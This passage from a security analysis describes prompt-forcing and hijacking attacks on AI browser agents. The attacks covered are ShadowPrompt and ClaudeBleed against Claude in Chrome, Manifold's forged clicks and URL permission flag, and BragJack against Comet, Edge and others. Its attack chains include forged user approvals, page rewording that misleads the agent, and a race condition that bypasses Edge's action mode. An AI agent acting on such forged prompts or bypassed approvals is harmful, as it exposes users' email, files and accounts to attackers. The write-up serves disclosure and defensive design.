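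Such entries are not unusual. Google's security advice for extension developers is to accept messages only from trusted sources, and its example is an imaginary "Super Safe Extension" that accepts them from every subdomain of google.com.

### An old CAPTCHA on a trusted address

An attacker with only their own website could not exploit the wildcard, because Chrome would not deliver messages from addresses outside claude.ai. Yomtov therefore looked for a subdomain where he could run his own code, and found that Arkose Labs served its CAPTCHA from a-cdn.claude.ai.

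Most of the CAPTCHA components he examined were sound, but one had a version number in its URL. He tried earlier numbers and found an old version still online. It had an XSS flaw that the current version did not.

The newer version protected nobody as long as the older one stayed on the server, because the attacker chose which version to load. A software update normally protects people because they stop using the old version.

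The XSS flaw would not have been very useful by itself either. It let an attacker run code at a-cdn.claude.ai, but that is a different origin from claude.ai, so the same-origin policy would still have kept the code from reading the user's conversations there. The attacker could perhaps have shown a fake login form at an address that looked like Anthropic's, but could not have accessed the user's Gmail. The code became dangerous because the extension let a-cdn.claude.ai send prompts to an assistant that can act on other sites, and the same-origin policy does not cover such prompts.

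### From the hidden frame to the panel

In Koi's attack, the instruction passed through several programs on its way to Claude. Each program checked something, or could have, but left a gap that carried over to the next.

1. **The CAPTCHA server.** The attacker's page loaded the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame, which displays one web page inside another. The server supplied the outdated file and did not stop an unrelated website from framing it. CAPTCHAs have to appear inside other pages, so a request of this kind would not have looked odd. At this point, the same-origin policy still kept the attacker's page from reading or changing the contents of the frame.
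2. **The CAPTCHA's message handler.** The attacker's page sent the frame a message. Browsers allow this between origins and tell the receiving page where a message came from, but OWASP's *PostMessage Security in Chrome Extensions*, a presentation from a software security organisation, notes that the developer is responsible for checking the origin. The CAPTCHA checked what kind of message it had received but not who had sent it. Its design assumed that the surrounding page was a legitimate one.
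3. **The CAPTCHA's display.** The message could replace the wording of the puzzle. The component inserted the new wording into the page as HTML, the language of web pages, without removing any code, on the assumption that it would only ever be text for the user to read. The browser then ran the attacker's code as part of a page at a-cdn.claude.ai.
4. **The extension's list of origins.** The attacker's code sent an onboarding message to Claude in Chrome. The extension checked that the sender's address was under claude.ai, which was true. It assumed that Anthropic controlled whatever ran at such an address.
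5. **The onboarding handler.** The extension recognised the type of message and put the enclosed prompt in the panel as a user request. It did not check whether the user was going through onboarding or had asked for anything. Claude received the prompt with the same standing as one the user had typed.

As in the attack on Chrome's Gemini panel, the assistant's software relied on a genuine address. The Gemini attack required an extension to alter the page on its way to the panel, but here the flaw was already in the old CAPTCHA that Arkose's server delivered.

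Koi counts two flaws, the wildcard and the XSS. The onboarding handler should count as a third, because the attacker could not have written their own prompt if the extension had accepted only a fixed set of tasks. *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic later made this change in response to a different flaw, restricting outside senders to nine tasks in May 2026.

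### What Koi demonstrated

Koi's video shows a malicious website using Claude to steal an access token for a Google account. Such a token lets a program use the account without the password. Koi says this one was persistent and covered Gmail, Drive and contacts, so the attacker could have kept using the account after the victim closed the page.

Koi also says that an attacker could read files in Google Drive, export the user's conversations with AI systems and send email as the user, but it doesn't demonstrate any of these separately. The Drive claim follows fairly directly from having a token that covers Drive. The other two are plausible given the extension's general abilities. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026), an outside programmer's reading of the extension's code, lists tools for clicking, typing, taking screenshots, running code in a page and inspecting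 its network traffic. That version came out after the fix, but Anthropic had already advertised several of these abilities in December.

The claim that the attack involved "no clicks, no permission prompts" needs the most qualification. It is accurate for the delivery of the instruction, since nothing in the chain asked the user to approve a prompt from a website, but Claude may still have needed approval to act on it. In the version that sshh12 examined, Claude asked the user by default before acting on a new domain, although the user could grant permanent permission for a domain. Anthropic's guide to permissions describes another setting, formerly called "Act without asking", in which Claude doesn't pause for approval at all.

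Koi does not report which setting it used. If the January version worked like the later one, a user with the default setting would have seen a request for approval before Claude opened Gmail for the first time. A user who had turned approvals off, or had already given Claude lasting access to Gmail, would not have. Many people who use an assistant for email have presumably done one or the other, because constant approval requests are tiresome. Still, Koi's description of an attacker who "completely controls your browser" would fit them much better than users who would have seen the request.

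Koi also says the victim "sees nothing". The frame was invisible, but the prompt appeared in Claude's panel, and the demonstration ran in the active tab. Koi says the website could instead have worked in background tabs, and opened the panel if it was closed. A user looking at the panel might have noticed a task they had not requested, but Claude would already have been working on it.

### The fixes

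The dates in the table come from Koi.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 26, 2025 | Koi reports the attack to Anthropic |
| December 27 | Anthropic confirms it |
| January 15, 2026 | Anthropic releases a fix for the extension |
| January 18 | Koi finds that the attack no longer works |
| January 27 | Anthropic closes the report |
| January 29 | Anthropic reopens it because of the flaw in the CAPTCHA |
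| February 3 | Koi reports the XSS flaw to Arkose Labs |
| February 4 | Arkose Labs confirms it |
| February 19 | Arkose Labs fixes it |
| February 24 | Koi retests both fixes and the report is closed |

The Hacker News (2026) gives December 27 as the date of the report, which is probably a confusion with Anthropic's reply.

Anthropic replaced the wildcard with a check for one exact origin, https://claude.ai. The new version answered messages from other origins with the error "Untrusted origin". This suggests the check is in the extension's own code, since Chrome would otherwise have blocked the message before the extension could reply.

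The Hacker News attributes the fix to version 1.0.41, and Koi advises users to have at least that version. The fix may have arrived one version earlier, though Koi's advice would still be safe. The extension's Chrome Web Store page, Anthropic's *Claude*, dated version 1.0.40 January 15, the same day Koi gives for the fix. It dated version 1.0.41 January 28, ten days after Koi confirmed that the attack no longer worked.

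Anthropic reopened the report because some people still had older versions of the extension and would stay vulnerable until their browsers installed the update. Arkose blocked access to the old file on its server, which immediately stopped the attack for everyone, including people who had not updated. But that fix removed only one flawed file. Without Anthropic's change to the extension, an attacker who found another XSS flaw on any claude.ai subdomain could have sent prompts again.

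Arkose heard of the flaw 39 days after Anthropic did and fixed it 16 days later, so the old CAPTCHA stayed online for almost eight weeks after Koi's first report. The update to the extension kept most users safe for much of that time.

Koi's figure of more than three million users overstates how many people the flaw exposed, because it dates from when Koi published its report, two months after the fix. The store page showed 800,000 users with version 1.0.40, and 900,000 by the time Anthropic had released version 1.0.41. The number was growing quickly because Anthropic had opened the extension to all paying subscribers on December 18, eight days before Koi reported the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). Chromeboard's *Claude*, a page on an extension-tracking site, has since listed 24 million users, so a similar flaw would now expose far more people.

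Neither Koi nor The Hacker News reports that anyone used the attack against real users. Koi is the source of both the technical account and the evidence that Anthropic and Arkose accepted it, but the store's dates confirm that Anthropic released an update on the day Koi gives.

### What a wildcard admits

An entry for "every subdomain of claude.ai" in a list of trusted origins covers all code that anyone runs at those addresses, though a reader may take it to mean only Anthropic's. In December 2025 this included a supplier's CAPTCHA, along with a version the supplier had already replaced. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) makes the same point about third-party code and "the builds nobody deleted".

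The entry also covers subdomains that don't exist yet. If another team at the company sets up a subdomain for a supplier's help desk or a temporary test, the code there can immediately send prompts to the assistant. A security review of the extension would find nothing new because the extension's code has not changed, and the people who set up the subdomain would have little reason to think of the browser assistant. Comet's list of trusted addresses later turned out to include a test domain.

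Listing one exact origin avoids this problem and is easy when, as with onboarding, only one website needs to send the message. But the origin only identifies the address that sent the message, not who wrote it. Chromium's *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* forbids websites from sending messages to the browser's own privileged process outside the reviewed channels, because an encrypted connection cannot guarantee where a website's content came from and "you must assume any messages from websites are malicious". The rule doesn't apply to extensions, but Claude in Chrome can click and type on other websites, so a message that it accepts as a prompt can also do a great deal of damage.

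After the January fix, code at a-cdn.claude.ai could no longer send Claude a prompt, but scripts at claude.ai itself still could, and until May those prompts could contain any text. Other extensions can run scripts at claude.ai if the user has given them access to the site, and researchers soon used this to attack the same assistant.

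## Other extensions commanding Claude in Chrome, and forged approvals

On April 27, 2026, three months after Anthropic updated its extension to stop ShadowPrompt, LayerX told the company that an attacker could still send Claude in Chrome any prompt they chose by using another extension. LayerX had tested version 1.0.69, released five days earlier. LayerX published the flaw in May under the name ClaudeBleed.

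The attack used the same onboarding message as ShadowPrompt. Claude in Chrome still accepted that message from claude.ai itself. A hostile website would have needed an XSS flaw at that exact address to send it, but another extension only needed to be able to run a script there.

### Where a message came from and who wrote it

Claude in Chrome's externally_connectable setting listed claude.ai as a permitted outside sender. Chrome enforces this list and also gives the receiving extension the address of the page that sent a message, so the extension can do its own check. An ordinary script can't falsify this address, but LayerX didn't need to, because its message came from a page at claude.ai.

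One extension can also message another under its own ID, a fixed string that Chrome supplies to the recipient. The recipient can then reject messages from unknown IDs. LayerX avoided this check by running its script in the main world of the claude.ai page, alongside Anthropic's code, so the only sender information Claude in Chrome received was the address of Anthropic's website.

An origin check identifies the site a message came from, but not which code in the page wrote it. To reject LayerX's message, Claude in Chrome would have needed to identify that code, which Chrome doesn't report.

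LayerX recommends two ways of checking the sender. One is to have the website sign its requests with a token. This is hard to do securely, because a script in the page's main world may be able to read any token the page holds, or have the page's own code sign requests for it. The other is to accept messages only from known extension IDs, which Chrome can verify. But that would block the website, which Anthropic presumably built the channel for. If onboarding is the only reason to accept prompts from a web page, it would be simpler to stop accepting them.

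### What LayerX had Claude do

LayerX reports four demonstrations:

- Claude took a file from a Google Drive folder and shared it with an outsider.
- It sent an email on the attacker's behalf.
- It copied source code from a private repository on GitHub, a service where programmers store their work.
- It summarized the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

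LayerX says any extension could do this, "even one with no special permissions at all". As with LayerX's ChatGPT extension, the claim leaves out the access a content script needs. The Hacker News (2026) is more exact, saying the rogue extension must already be able to run a script on claude.ai.

Such an extension can already read the user's conversations on claude.ai and type into the chat box. Through ClaudeBleed it could also reach Gmail, Drive and GitHub without permission to access any of them. A user who read Chrome's warning at installation would have learned about the access to claude.ai but had no reason to suspect that the extension could reach their email.

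The extension could not see into Claude's panel, which is a separate extension page, so LayerX judged whether an attack had worked by its results, such as an email arriving or a file being shared. Claude consistently refused some actions, including sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders, and asked for confirmation before other sensitive ones.

LayerX found two ways past these obstacles. Claude did not tie the user's approval to a particular action, so the extension could supply the approval through the same channel as the prompt. LayerX also changed the wording of web pages so that Claude mistook a sensitive action for a harmless one.

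CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin to hijack victims’* describes the second method as a change to Claude's own interface, but LayerX's report refers to the pages Claude was working on. An extension with access only to claude.ai can't normally alter a page in Google Drive, so that part of the demonstration probably needed more access than LayerX's summary suggests.

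Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told CyberScoop that the case showed why watching an agent's prompts is not enough. A monitor that read only the prompt would have found a request to click an ordinary-looking button, with no indication of what the button did.

The details of these demonstrations come from LayerX, which published videos of them. Anthropic replied that it was already working on the problem, which supports the underlying finding.

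### The patch in version 1.0.70

Anthropic replied on April 28, one day after LayerX's report. It called the report a duplicate of an earlier one and said a fix "that removes the affected message handler" would ship in an upcoming release. The handler received onboarding messages. Without it, no script at claude.ai, whoever wrote it, could have sent Claude a prompt by this route.

Anthropic kept the handler in version 1.0.70, released on May 6, but added an approval step to the panel. The user now had to agree before Claude opened a site, used a page or summarized its content. This was stronger than the earlier confirmation because another extension can't click a button inside Claude's panel.

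But Claude waited for the user's approval only in "Ask before acting", the extension's default mode. LayerX found that its original attack still worked in "Act without asking" mode. The attack could also detect when a user had this mode on, so an attacker could have waited until then.

LayerX found that users who had kept the default were also vulnerable, because an extension could open a separate Claude panel that behaved as if they had chosen to skip approvals. In its video, an extension used version 1.0.70 to open a Drive file named "Top Secret" and share it with an outsider. LayerX dates this finding only to "shortly after release".

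Showing an approval request to every user would not have completely solved the problem. The request is for permission to act, and a user already working on their email with Claude may well approve another request to open Gmail. Nothing in LayerX's description suggests that the request showed where the prompt had come from.

Later in May, Anthropic stopped accepting free text from outside the extension and limited callers to nine preset tasks. LayerX could still send its own prompts to version 1.0.70, and version 1.0.72 had the restriction by May 21, so the change must have come in one of the two releases after the first patch.

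### Clicks that no user made

Manifold reported two more flaws to Anthropic on May 21, and they became public in July. The first involved a button on claude.ai that starts one of the preset tasks.

When a user clicks on a web page, the browser creates an event to notify the page's scripts. Scripts can also create click events, for instance to test a website automatically. The browser marks a click or keystroke event as trusted if it came from the user's device and not from a script, and scripts can't add this mark to events they create.

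Anthropic's extension runs a content script on claude.ai that waits for a click on the onboarding button. The script checks that the requested task is one of the nine, then has the extension open the panel with the matching prompt. It did not check whether the click was a trusted event, so another extension could imitate the click and start the task.

Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of code entered in the browser's developer console on claude.ai. According to its log, the browser marked the click as untrusted, but Claude's extension accepted it anyway. This was not a full test with a malicious extension, but an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai has the same access to the page's buttons. Those scripts don't need to run in the main world, because scripts in the isolated world share the page's elements and can create clicks on them.

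Even a perfect check of the sender would also have failed to stop the forged click. The background script received the message from Anthropic's own content script, which had treated a script's click as the user's. In ClaudeBleed, the message came from another extension's script.

Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects any click without the browser's mark. That would stop this attack, but users could still be misled about what they were clicking on, because an extension that can change the page can also relabel a button or replace it with another.

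The forged click started a task but did not approve the actions that followed. In the default mode, the panel still asked the user before Claude read anything, and the other extension could not click the panel's approval button. An approval button on a web page lacks that protection. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on November 4, 2026, describes an attack that used a script to click "Allow" on claude.ai and made Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for work on the user's computer, install software.

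### What the preset tasks prevented

All four of LayerX's demonstrations required the attacker to write the prompt. Someone had to name the outsider who would receive the file, or tell Claude to delete the email afterwards. After the May restriction, an attacker could only choose from this list:

| Preset tasks | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Three practice tasks | Introducing new users to the assistant |
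| DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow | Working on a food delivery, a sales management and a property website |
| Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar | Reading email, the latest document with its comments, and the calendar |

The list contains no GitHub task and doesn't let the attacker enter an address. If Claude reads the user's email, its answer appears in the panel, which the other extension can't see, so starting the Gmail task doesn't by itself give the attacker any of the user's messages. This is a much smaller danger than ClaudeBleed, although some press accounts conflated the two. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) warns that an extension could have Claude send emails or copy private repositories, which describes LayerX's attack before the restriction.

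The tasks could still do harm. According to Clubic's *Claude pour Chrome*, the calendar task could create meetings as well as read them. An attacker could also try to combine the forged click with indirect prompt injection, by emailing the user hidden instructions and then starting the Gmail task so that Claude reads them when the attacker chooses. This attack would work only if Claude obeyed those instructions, and nobody has reported demonstrating it.

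Malwarebytes also observes that the restriction changed which requests an extension could make without changing who could make them. A preset task that the user didn't request is still a forged prompt, even though Anthropic wrote its text. Manifold got the same result with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, as one would expect if the fault lies in the Claude in Chrome extension.

Manifold gave the flaw a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 under "Act without asking", where the task ran without asking for approval. The gap makes sense, but 9.6 seems high when the attacker can't write the prompt and may never see the answer.

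### A permission setting in the panel's address

Manifold's second finding was that Claude's panel would start with permission checks turned off, without asking the user, if its address contained a certain setting. Web developers often put settings in addresses, and extension pages can use the same method. A red banner warned that Claude could now take most actions online, but it appeared only after the session was already running.

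According to TechRadar, only Anthropic's scheduled-tasks feature was supposed to create such an address. The feature has a reasonable purpose, since a task that runs at six in the morning can't wait for somebody to click. Anthropic closed Manifold's report as merely informative, on the grounds that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

Manifold agreed that an attacker could not create the address from outside at the time. But it was concerned that the panel did not check whether the user had approved an unattended task and relied entirely on other code to keep attackers from getting the address. A later mistake elsewhere, such as an XSS flaw in the extension's options page, could expose the setting. Combined with the forged click, that would let another extension start the Gmail task without approval.

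Only weeks earlier, LayerX had actually opened a panel without approvals in version 1.0.70, whatever mode the user had chosen. If both companies are right, Anthropic had probably closed LayerX's route by version 1.0.72, but the panel still had no check of its own. In CometJacking, too, a link contained a setting that the user had not chosen, and it changed where Comet looked for information.

Manifold recommends that the panel ignore any permission setting in its address and always start by asking. Scheduled tasks would then need another way to show that the user had agreed to them, such as a record of approved tasks that the extension checks when each task starts. An attacker who controlled the address could then start only tasks the user had already approved.

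Approvals and mode settings are commands to the assistant. An approval releases a waiting action, and a change of mode approves many later actions in advance. A developer looking for prompt injection could easily overlook them because they contain no prompt. But the paths that carry them are internal instruction channels, and a vendor has to check who is using those channels as carefully as it checks who supplied the text of a prompt.

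### Anthropic's response and the state of the fixes

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports on May 22 and then closed both. It said that the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". But according to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked its internal report on the problem as resolved before June 9. On July 7, Manifold found that the relevant code in version 1.0.80 was still identical to that in version 1.0.72, eight releases earlier.

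The Hacker News checked Manifold's findings by downloading version 1.0.80 of the extension from the Chrome Web Store and going through all 90 of its JavaScript files. The code that handled the onboarding click didn't check that the click was a trusted event, and the panel still took its permission setting from its URL. This makes Manifold's findings better supported than most claims about these assistants, though inspecting the code doesn't show how much an attacker could gain from the missing check.

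As of July 14, Anthropic had issued no advisory or public response to Manifold's findings, and neither flaw had a CVE. It also hadn't answered CyberScoop's questions about ClaudeBleed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether "resolved" meant a further fix was coming or that Anthropic considered the remaining risk acceptable.

Users could partly protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions with access to claude.ai. Malwarebytes suggested disabling Claude in Chrome on computers used for sensitive email or business accounts until Anthropic released a more complete fix.

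Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* dates the next version, 1.0.81, to July 16. No public source appears to establish whether that version or a later one fixed the two flaws. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported on August 27 that the extension had become generally available on all paid plans. Its panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, so Manifold's results may not apply to the new panel. Enterprise customers keep the older panel until an administrator enables the new one.

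The approval modes have changed as well, as Anthropic explains in its guide to permissions:

| Current mode | Earlier name | What happens before Claude acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user approves or denies each action |
| Automatically approve | None given | Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user |
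| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nobody approves the action, and there is no automatic check |

The Cowork panel defaults to "Automatically approve." Manifold based its lower severity score on the assumption that the user would have to approve a forged task, which is no longer certain under this default. An automatic review might stop an attempt to send private files to a stranger. It would probably be less likely to stop Claude from reading the user's latest email, since users often ask for that.

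Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its original set of prompt injection tests succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Cowork. That is a good result, but the tests measure whether the model resists hostile instructions, and Manifold's forged click did not give the model any.

In September 2026, Forever Security announced that an extension could take over several assistants, including Claude in Chrome, by altering the trusted pages that send them commands. *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026) reports five affected browsers.

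## One method against Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude (BragJack)

Gal Weizman found the flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel while he worked at Unit 42. After moving to Forever Security, he tried the same idea on other assistants, and the company published the results in September 2026 under the name BragJack. His extension gained control of the AI agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The "five hijacked browsers" in headlines include Chrome, whose flaw Google had fixed in January, and Claude in Chrome, which is an extension. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), a Russian news report, includes Weizman's caution that these were demonstrations and that nobody had seen a real attack of this kind.

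### Why one page is enough

In Forever Security's terms, the assistant has a "brain" on the server and a "body" in the browser. When the model decides to open a tab, the vendor's web page relays the command and the body carries it out. The body can check that a command came from the page it trusts, but not whether the model issued it.

An attacker who can run code in that page therefore doesn't have to break into the vendor's servers or find a memory error in the browser. Weizman's extension ran code there using declarativeNetRequest and permission to change web pages. In Chrome, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge*, the extension weakened the Gemini app's protections and took over one of the scripts the app loads.

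Once inside the page, the attacker's code can send commands directly to the body, as it did to start Chrome's camera. It can also send the brain a prompt in the user's name, which the model then turns into commands. Forever Security calls this second technique Prompt Forcing.

A prompt saves the attacker a lot of work. To steal email with ordinary extension code, they would have to write a program that finds the messages on a particular mail site, and rewrite it when the site changes. An agent needs only a sentence or two of instructions, which it can follow even on sites the attacker has never seen. "Forcing" is a slightly strong word for this. The attacker can force the assistant to receive the prompt as a user request, but the model can still refuse, as Claude did with some of LayerX's requests.

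Xakep says that the browser's normal AI component does the stealing, which may make the attack harder for security software to detect. A scanner might recognise the extension, but it would not flag an assistant opening the user's inbox as unusual. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* goes further and says that the attacks use no malicious code and are therefore invisible to traditional detection tools. This can't be quite right, since the extension has to contain the code that alters the trusted page.

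### Comet's test domain

Comet's agent is a built-in extension that accepted commands from several Perplexity domains. One was a test address under perplexity.com, which Xakep describes as less well protected than the main site, perplexity.ai.

The test address normally redirected visitors to the main site. This accidentally gave it some protection, because a browser that receives a redirect goes straight to the new address, leaving no page at the old one for an extension to alter. Weizman's extension stopped the redirect and put its own script in the page that loaded instead. The agent then received commands from an address on its list and carried them out.

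Comet did not check whether another extension had altered the page, and its public version had no good reason to trust the test domain. Developers may need a test site that can command the agent, but Perplexity could have limited this to internal versions of Comet. Removing the test domain from the list of trusted domains would have closed this route. Other routes through Perplexity's pages might have remained, depending on how well Comet protected perplexity.ai from other extensions. Weizman's choice of the test domain suggests that the main site was at least harder to alter.

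In Weizman's email demonstration, the extension was already installed and the browser was logged in to a test email account. The script in the Perplexity page gave the agent its task. The agent opened the mailbox by itself, read the last five messages, summarized them and sent the summary to another address. Once the prompt was delivered, Comet did only ordinary work, since people use it to read and send email.

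As in ClaudeBleed, the extension in principle needed no access to the mail site itself, only to the Perplexity address that commanded the agent.

Besides controlling the agent in Comet, Weizman's extension could read any file on the computer and list the sites the user had visited, according to The Hacker News. Perplexity had restricted access to local files in response to Zenity's calendar invitation attack, and that restriction was working by February 13, 2026. Weizman worked on Comet in 2026, but the published accounts don't make clear whether he tested it before or after that date. If he tested it after, the restriction must have blocked the route Zenity used but not the one through the trusted page.

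### An earlier dispute over Perplexity's pages

In November 2025, SquareX had reported another way to get from Perplexity's website to the user's computer. It involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server can be a program on the user's own computer, such as one that lets an assistant search a folder of documents. Comet had an interface that let its built-in agent extension start such programs.

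Starting a program is a much greater power than browsers normally give to an extension, let alone a website. SquareX found that Perplexity's website could reach this interface through the agent extension. In its demonstration, a malicious extension imitated one of Comet's built-in extensions and inserted a script into a page at perplexity.ai. The script made the agent extension run ransomware.

Perplexity called the research false. It said the user would have to turn on the browser's developer mode and load the malicious extension by hand, and that Comet asked for consent before it set up a local MCP server. SquareX later reported that Perplexity had nevertheless disabled the interface in an unannounced update.

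Perplexity's objection is reasonable against SquareX's particular demonstration, since few users would turn on developer mode for a stranger, but it is less convincing as a defense of the design. SquareX used the imitation extension only to get a script into the page, and an XSS flaw on perplexity.ai could have done the same without any extension. BragJack later showed that an extension with common permissions could also get code into a Perplexity page that the agent trusted. Disabling the interface limited what such code could do, but the agent still followed instructions from Perplexity's pages.

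### Edge's two modes

Copilot in Edge had an additional defense. Microsoft had divided the agent into two modes, Think and Do, and it could act only in Do. An attacker limited to Think mode would have got an answer but could not have made Copilot send an email.

According to Clubic, Weizman got in through a marketing page that Microsoft had left accessible. To get from there to an agent that could act, he used a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of two operations. For example, if two people each try to withdraw $100 from an account that holds $100, and both cash machines read the balance before either has updated it, both withdrawals go through.

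In Edge, the two operations were the arrival of a prompt and the change of mode. Xakep reports that Weizman could insert his prompt while the agent was switching modes and then restore its ability to act. The agent then carried out the prompt.

Edge had apparently checked the prompt and the mode separately, so each looked acceptable when checked. Microsoft could have avoided this by tying each prompt to its sender and the mode in which it arrived, then checking all three again before the agent's first action. The division into modes was still worthwhile, because an attacker needed more than control of a trusted page. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-55945, on July 2, 2026, in Edge 150.0.4078.48.

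Clubic says all five attacks used a domain that the vendor should have retired after internal testing. This is roughly true of Comet's test domain and perhaps of Edge's marketing page, but not of Chrome, where the extension altered gemini.google.com, the public Gemini site.

### Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome

Public reports give much less detail about the other two products. Xakep mentions them in one sentence, as targets of similar attacks. Clubic adds that an attacker could extract emails and whatever data the agent displayed. Neither identifies the page that Opera Neon trusted or the check it lacked.

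For Claude in Chrome, the trusted page was presumably on claude.ai, as in ClaudeBleed. But by May 21, Anthropic had limited outside senders to nine preset tasks, none of which would send the user's email to an attacker. If Weizman could give Claude any prompt, he either tested a version from before that restriction or found a path it did not cover. In the first case, Anthropic may have closed the route before BragJack became public.

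Anthropic paid a bounty for the report, which suggests it accepted the finding as valid and new. Companies usually pay only for the first report of a flaw, and Anthropic had dismissed LayerX's report of ClaudeBleed as a duplicate.

The Hacker News notes that the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE and rest on Forever Security's own account. Clubic describes all five flaws as fixed but details only Google's and Microsoft's fixes. Users of Chrome and Edge can compare their version number with a published one, but users of the other three have no number to check against and can only install the latest update.

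### Comparing the five products

Forever Security published a comparison of what its attack achieved in each product. The table combines it with the severity scores.

| Result | Chrome | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the AI agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local files | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
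| Screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Browser profile | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CVE | CVE-2026-0628 | None | CVE-2026-55945 | None | None |
| Severity score | 8.8 | None | 4.2 | None | None |
| Bounty | $7,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $900 | $600 |

Comet was the worst case because the attacker gained everything on the list except the camera and microphone. Forever Security attributes this to the broad powers Perplexity gave the agent when it built Comet around AI.

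Control of the agent, the only "Yes" in the columns for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, is more serious than a single entry makes it look. The other rows probably record what the hijacked page could obtain directly from the browser, and an agent can often get similar information through its normal work. For example, an agent that can't open a file on the computer may still be able to open the same file in the user's Google Drive.

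Zenity's tests of five AI browsers and assistants, presented at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, 2026, support this reading. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, all of the assistants could quickly summarize the user's browsing history, including Copilot in Edge and Claude in Chrome, which both have a "No" for history in Forever Security's comparison. Zenity also had Claude wait for one-time codes to arrive in the user's email and use them to log in to accounts protected by a second factor. Zenity hid its instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, but an attacker with a forged prompt would direct the same agent.

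In Chrome, by contrast, Zenity could not get Gemini to interfere with local files, but the extension in Gemini's panel had read them before Google fixed that flaw. The extension called the panel's functions directly, so it did not need Gemini to act. Limiting what an agent will do therefore doesn't protect the functions available to the page around it.

Accounts differ on whether the user has to click. The Hacker News writes that the extension, once installed, could reach each assistant "with a single click", but the comparison it reproduces lists all five attacks as needing no clicks, and Clubic says the same. In Chrome, the click opened Gemini. For the other products, the extension might be able to open the trusted page itself, since extensions can open tabs. Either way, the user must first install the extension, so BragJack requires more from the victim than ShadowPrompt, which needed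 only a visit to a web page.

### Why Edge scored 4.2 and Chrome 8.8

Edge's flaw scored less than half as much as Chrome's, which seems odd because only the attack on Edge gave control of the agent. The standard severity formula combines how hard an attack is with how much damage it does. For Chrome, CISA rated the attack easy and the harm high in every category.

Suppose that an assessor starts from CISA's entries for Chrome and changes them to suit Edge:

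| Entries changed | Resulting score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.8 |
| Attack is difficult | 7.5 |
| Low harm to confidentiality and integrity, none to availability | 5.4 |
| Both of these changes | 4.2 |

Other entries can also produce 4.2, but these fit the attack well. A race condition depends on timing, which usually makes an attack harder to repeat, and Weizman obtained no files, screenshots or camera access in Edge. Most of the gap comes from the lower estimate of harm.

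That estimate is open to question. An agent that can read the user's email and send messages can do serious damage even if the browser still works as it should. The formula was not designed for a program that acts in dozens of other services on someone's behalf, so the score depends heavily on whether the assessor counts damage in those services. Microsoft normally scores flaws in its own products, so the two scores probably come from different assessors. CISA's 8.8 was also somewhat high. The scores are therefore poor evidence that Chrome's flaw was twice as dangerous as Edge's.

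The bounties are not a much better guide. The five payments add up to $20,500, which Forever Security rounds to about $20,000. Clubic attributes the differences to the nature of the flaws, saying that vendors pay more for access to files or a camera than for control of an agent. This fits the $7,000 payments for Chrome and Comet, but it doesn't explain why the payments for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome range from $600 to $5,000, since all three have identical results in Forever Security's comparison. The vendors' bounty budgets and rules probably explain more of that difference than the danger to users does.

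### Browsers inside coding assistants

In October 2026, Forever Security reported related problems in five AI coding tools with a small built-in browser, which the assistant uses to preview a project or read a web page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming tool separate from Copilot in Edge, that went further than BragJack, where the trusted address was genuine. The application took the page's address from the page itself and checked only that it looked like a web address, so Forever Security's page could display the address of GitHub's login page.

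GitHub Copilot has a fix, but on October 29 OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code were still vulnerable to a different flaw, which let one file in a project read other files on the computer. Microsoft and Anthropic, whose Claude Desktop had a similar flaw, declined Forever Security's reports because the developer must first agree to trust the project's folder. Weizman replied that the tools are unusable without this agreement, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic was not entirely consistent, since it declined Forever Security's July 23 report but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day.

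## Forged messages between browser processes: a study of nine products

Weizman's attack worked only if the user installed a malicious extension. Lee and colleagues, from KAIST, Oregon State University and Seoul National University, studied an attacker who controls only a web page but can exploit a memory error to take over the renderer process that displays it. They tested nine products. The attacker could read stored secrets in all nine and give orders to the assistant in eight.

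### What site isolation protects

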